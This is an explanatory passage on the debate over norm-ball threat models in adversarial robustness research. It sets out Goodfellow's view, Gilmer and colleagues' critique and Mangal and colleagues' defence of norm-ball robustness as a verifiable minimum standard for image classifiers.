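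Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He wrote that for security, the number of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other networks. The best classifier then depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a network with a form of adversarial training was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

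The failure to find an example in 2018 does not prove that none exists. Mangal and colleagues list demonstrated attacks on face recognition, traffic-sign recognition and ad-blockers. The attacks on face and traffic-sign recognition used special glasses, printed T-shirts and patches on signs. These changes are visible, so they support Gilmer and colleagues' argument. The ad-blocker case is closer to the norm-ball setting, because an advertiser may control every pixel and wants readers to see the same advertisement, but the advertiser could probably still make changes that readers would notice and not mind.

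The norm ball can also overstate an attacker's power. Mangal and colleagues note that it assumes complete control over the input, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a street sign cannot choose the value of every pixel in a car's camera image. Robust accuracy may therefore understate a classifier's robustness to some attacks and overstate it for others.

### The case for the norm ball

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his coauthors intended the norm ball in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the solutions had not carried over. Ease of evaluation is still an advantage, because the ball extends each existing label to a large set of new images without anyone having to look at them.

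A norm ball is precisely defined, so anyone can check whether a perturbation is allowed. A critic can therefore disprove a reported robust accuracy by publishing enough allowed perturbations that fool the classifier, and others can verify these without trusting the attack that found them.

The alternatives are harder to check. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and people disagree about unclear images. A second network could judge whether two images look alike, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool both networks. A certificate that relied on the second network would then be unsound. They argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning formally enough to certify it.

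Mangal and colleagues defend norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement for classifiers in security-critical uses. A reliable classifier should not change its answer because of a change people cannot see. One that does is relying on patterns that mean nothing to people, which is a fault whether or not a real attacker would exploit it. Passing the test is weaker evidence of reliability than failing is of unreliability, because a classifier that passes may still fail on a rotated photograph or a covered sign.

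The argument depends on the true label staying the same throughout the ball, so it is weaker at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 than at smaller radii. At 1/255 or 2/255 on CIFAR-10, changes in the true label should explain very few failures, so low robust accuracy there is clear evidence of a fault in the classifier.
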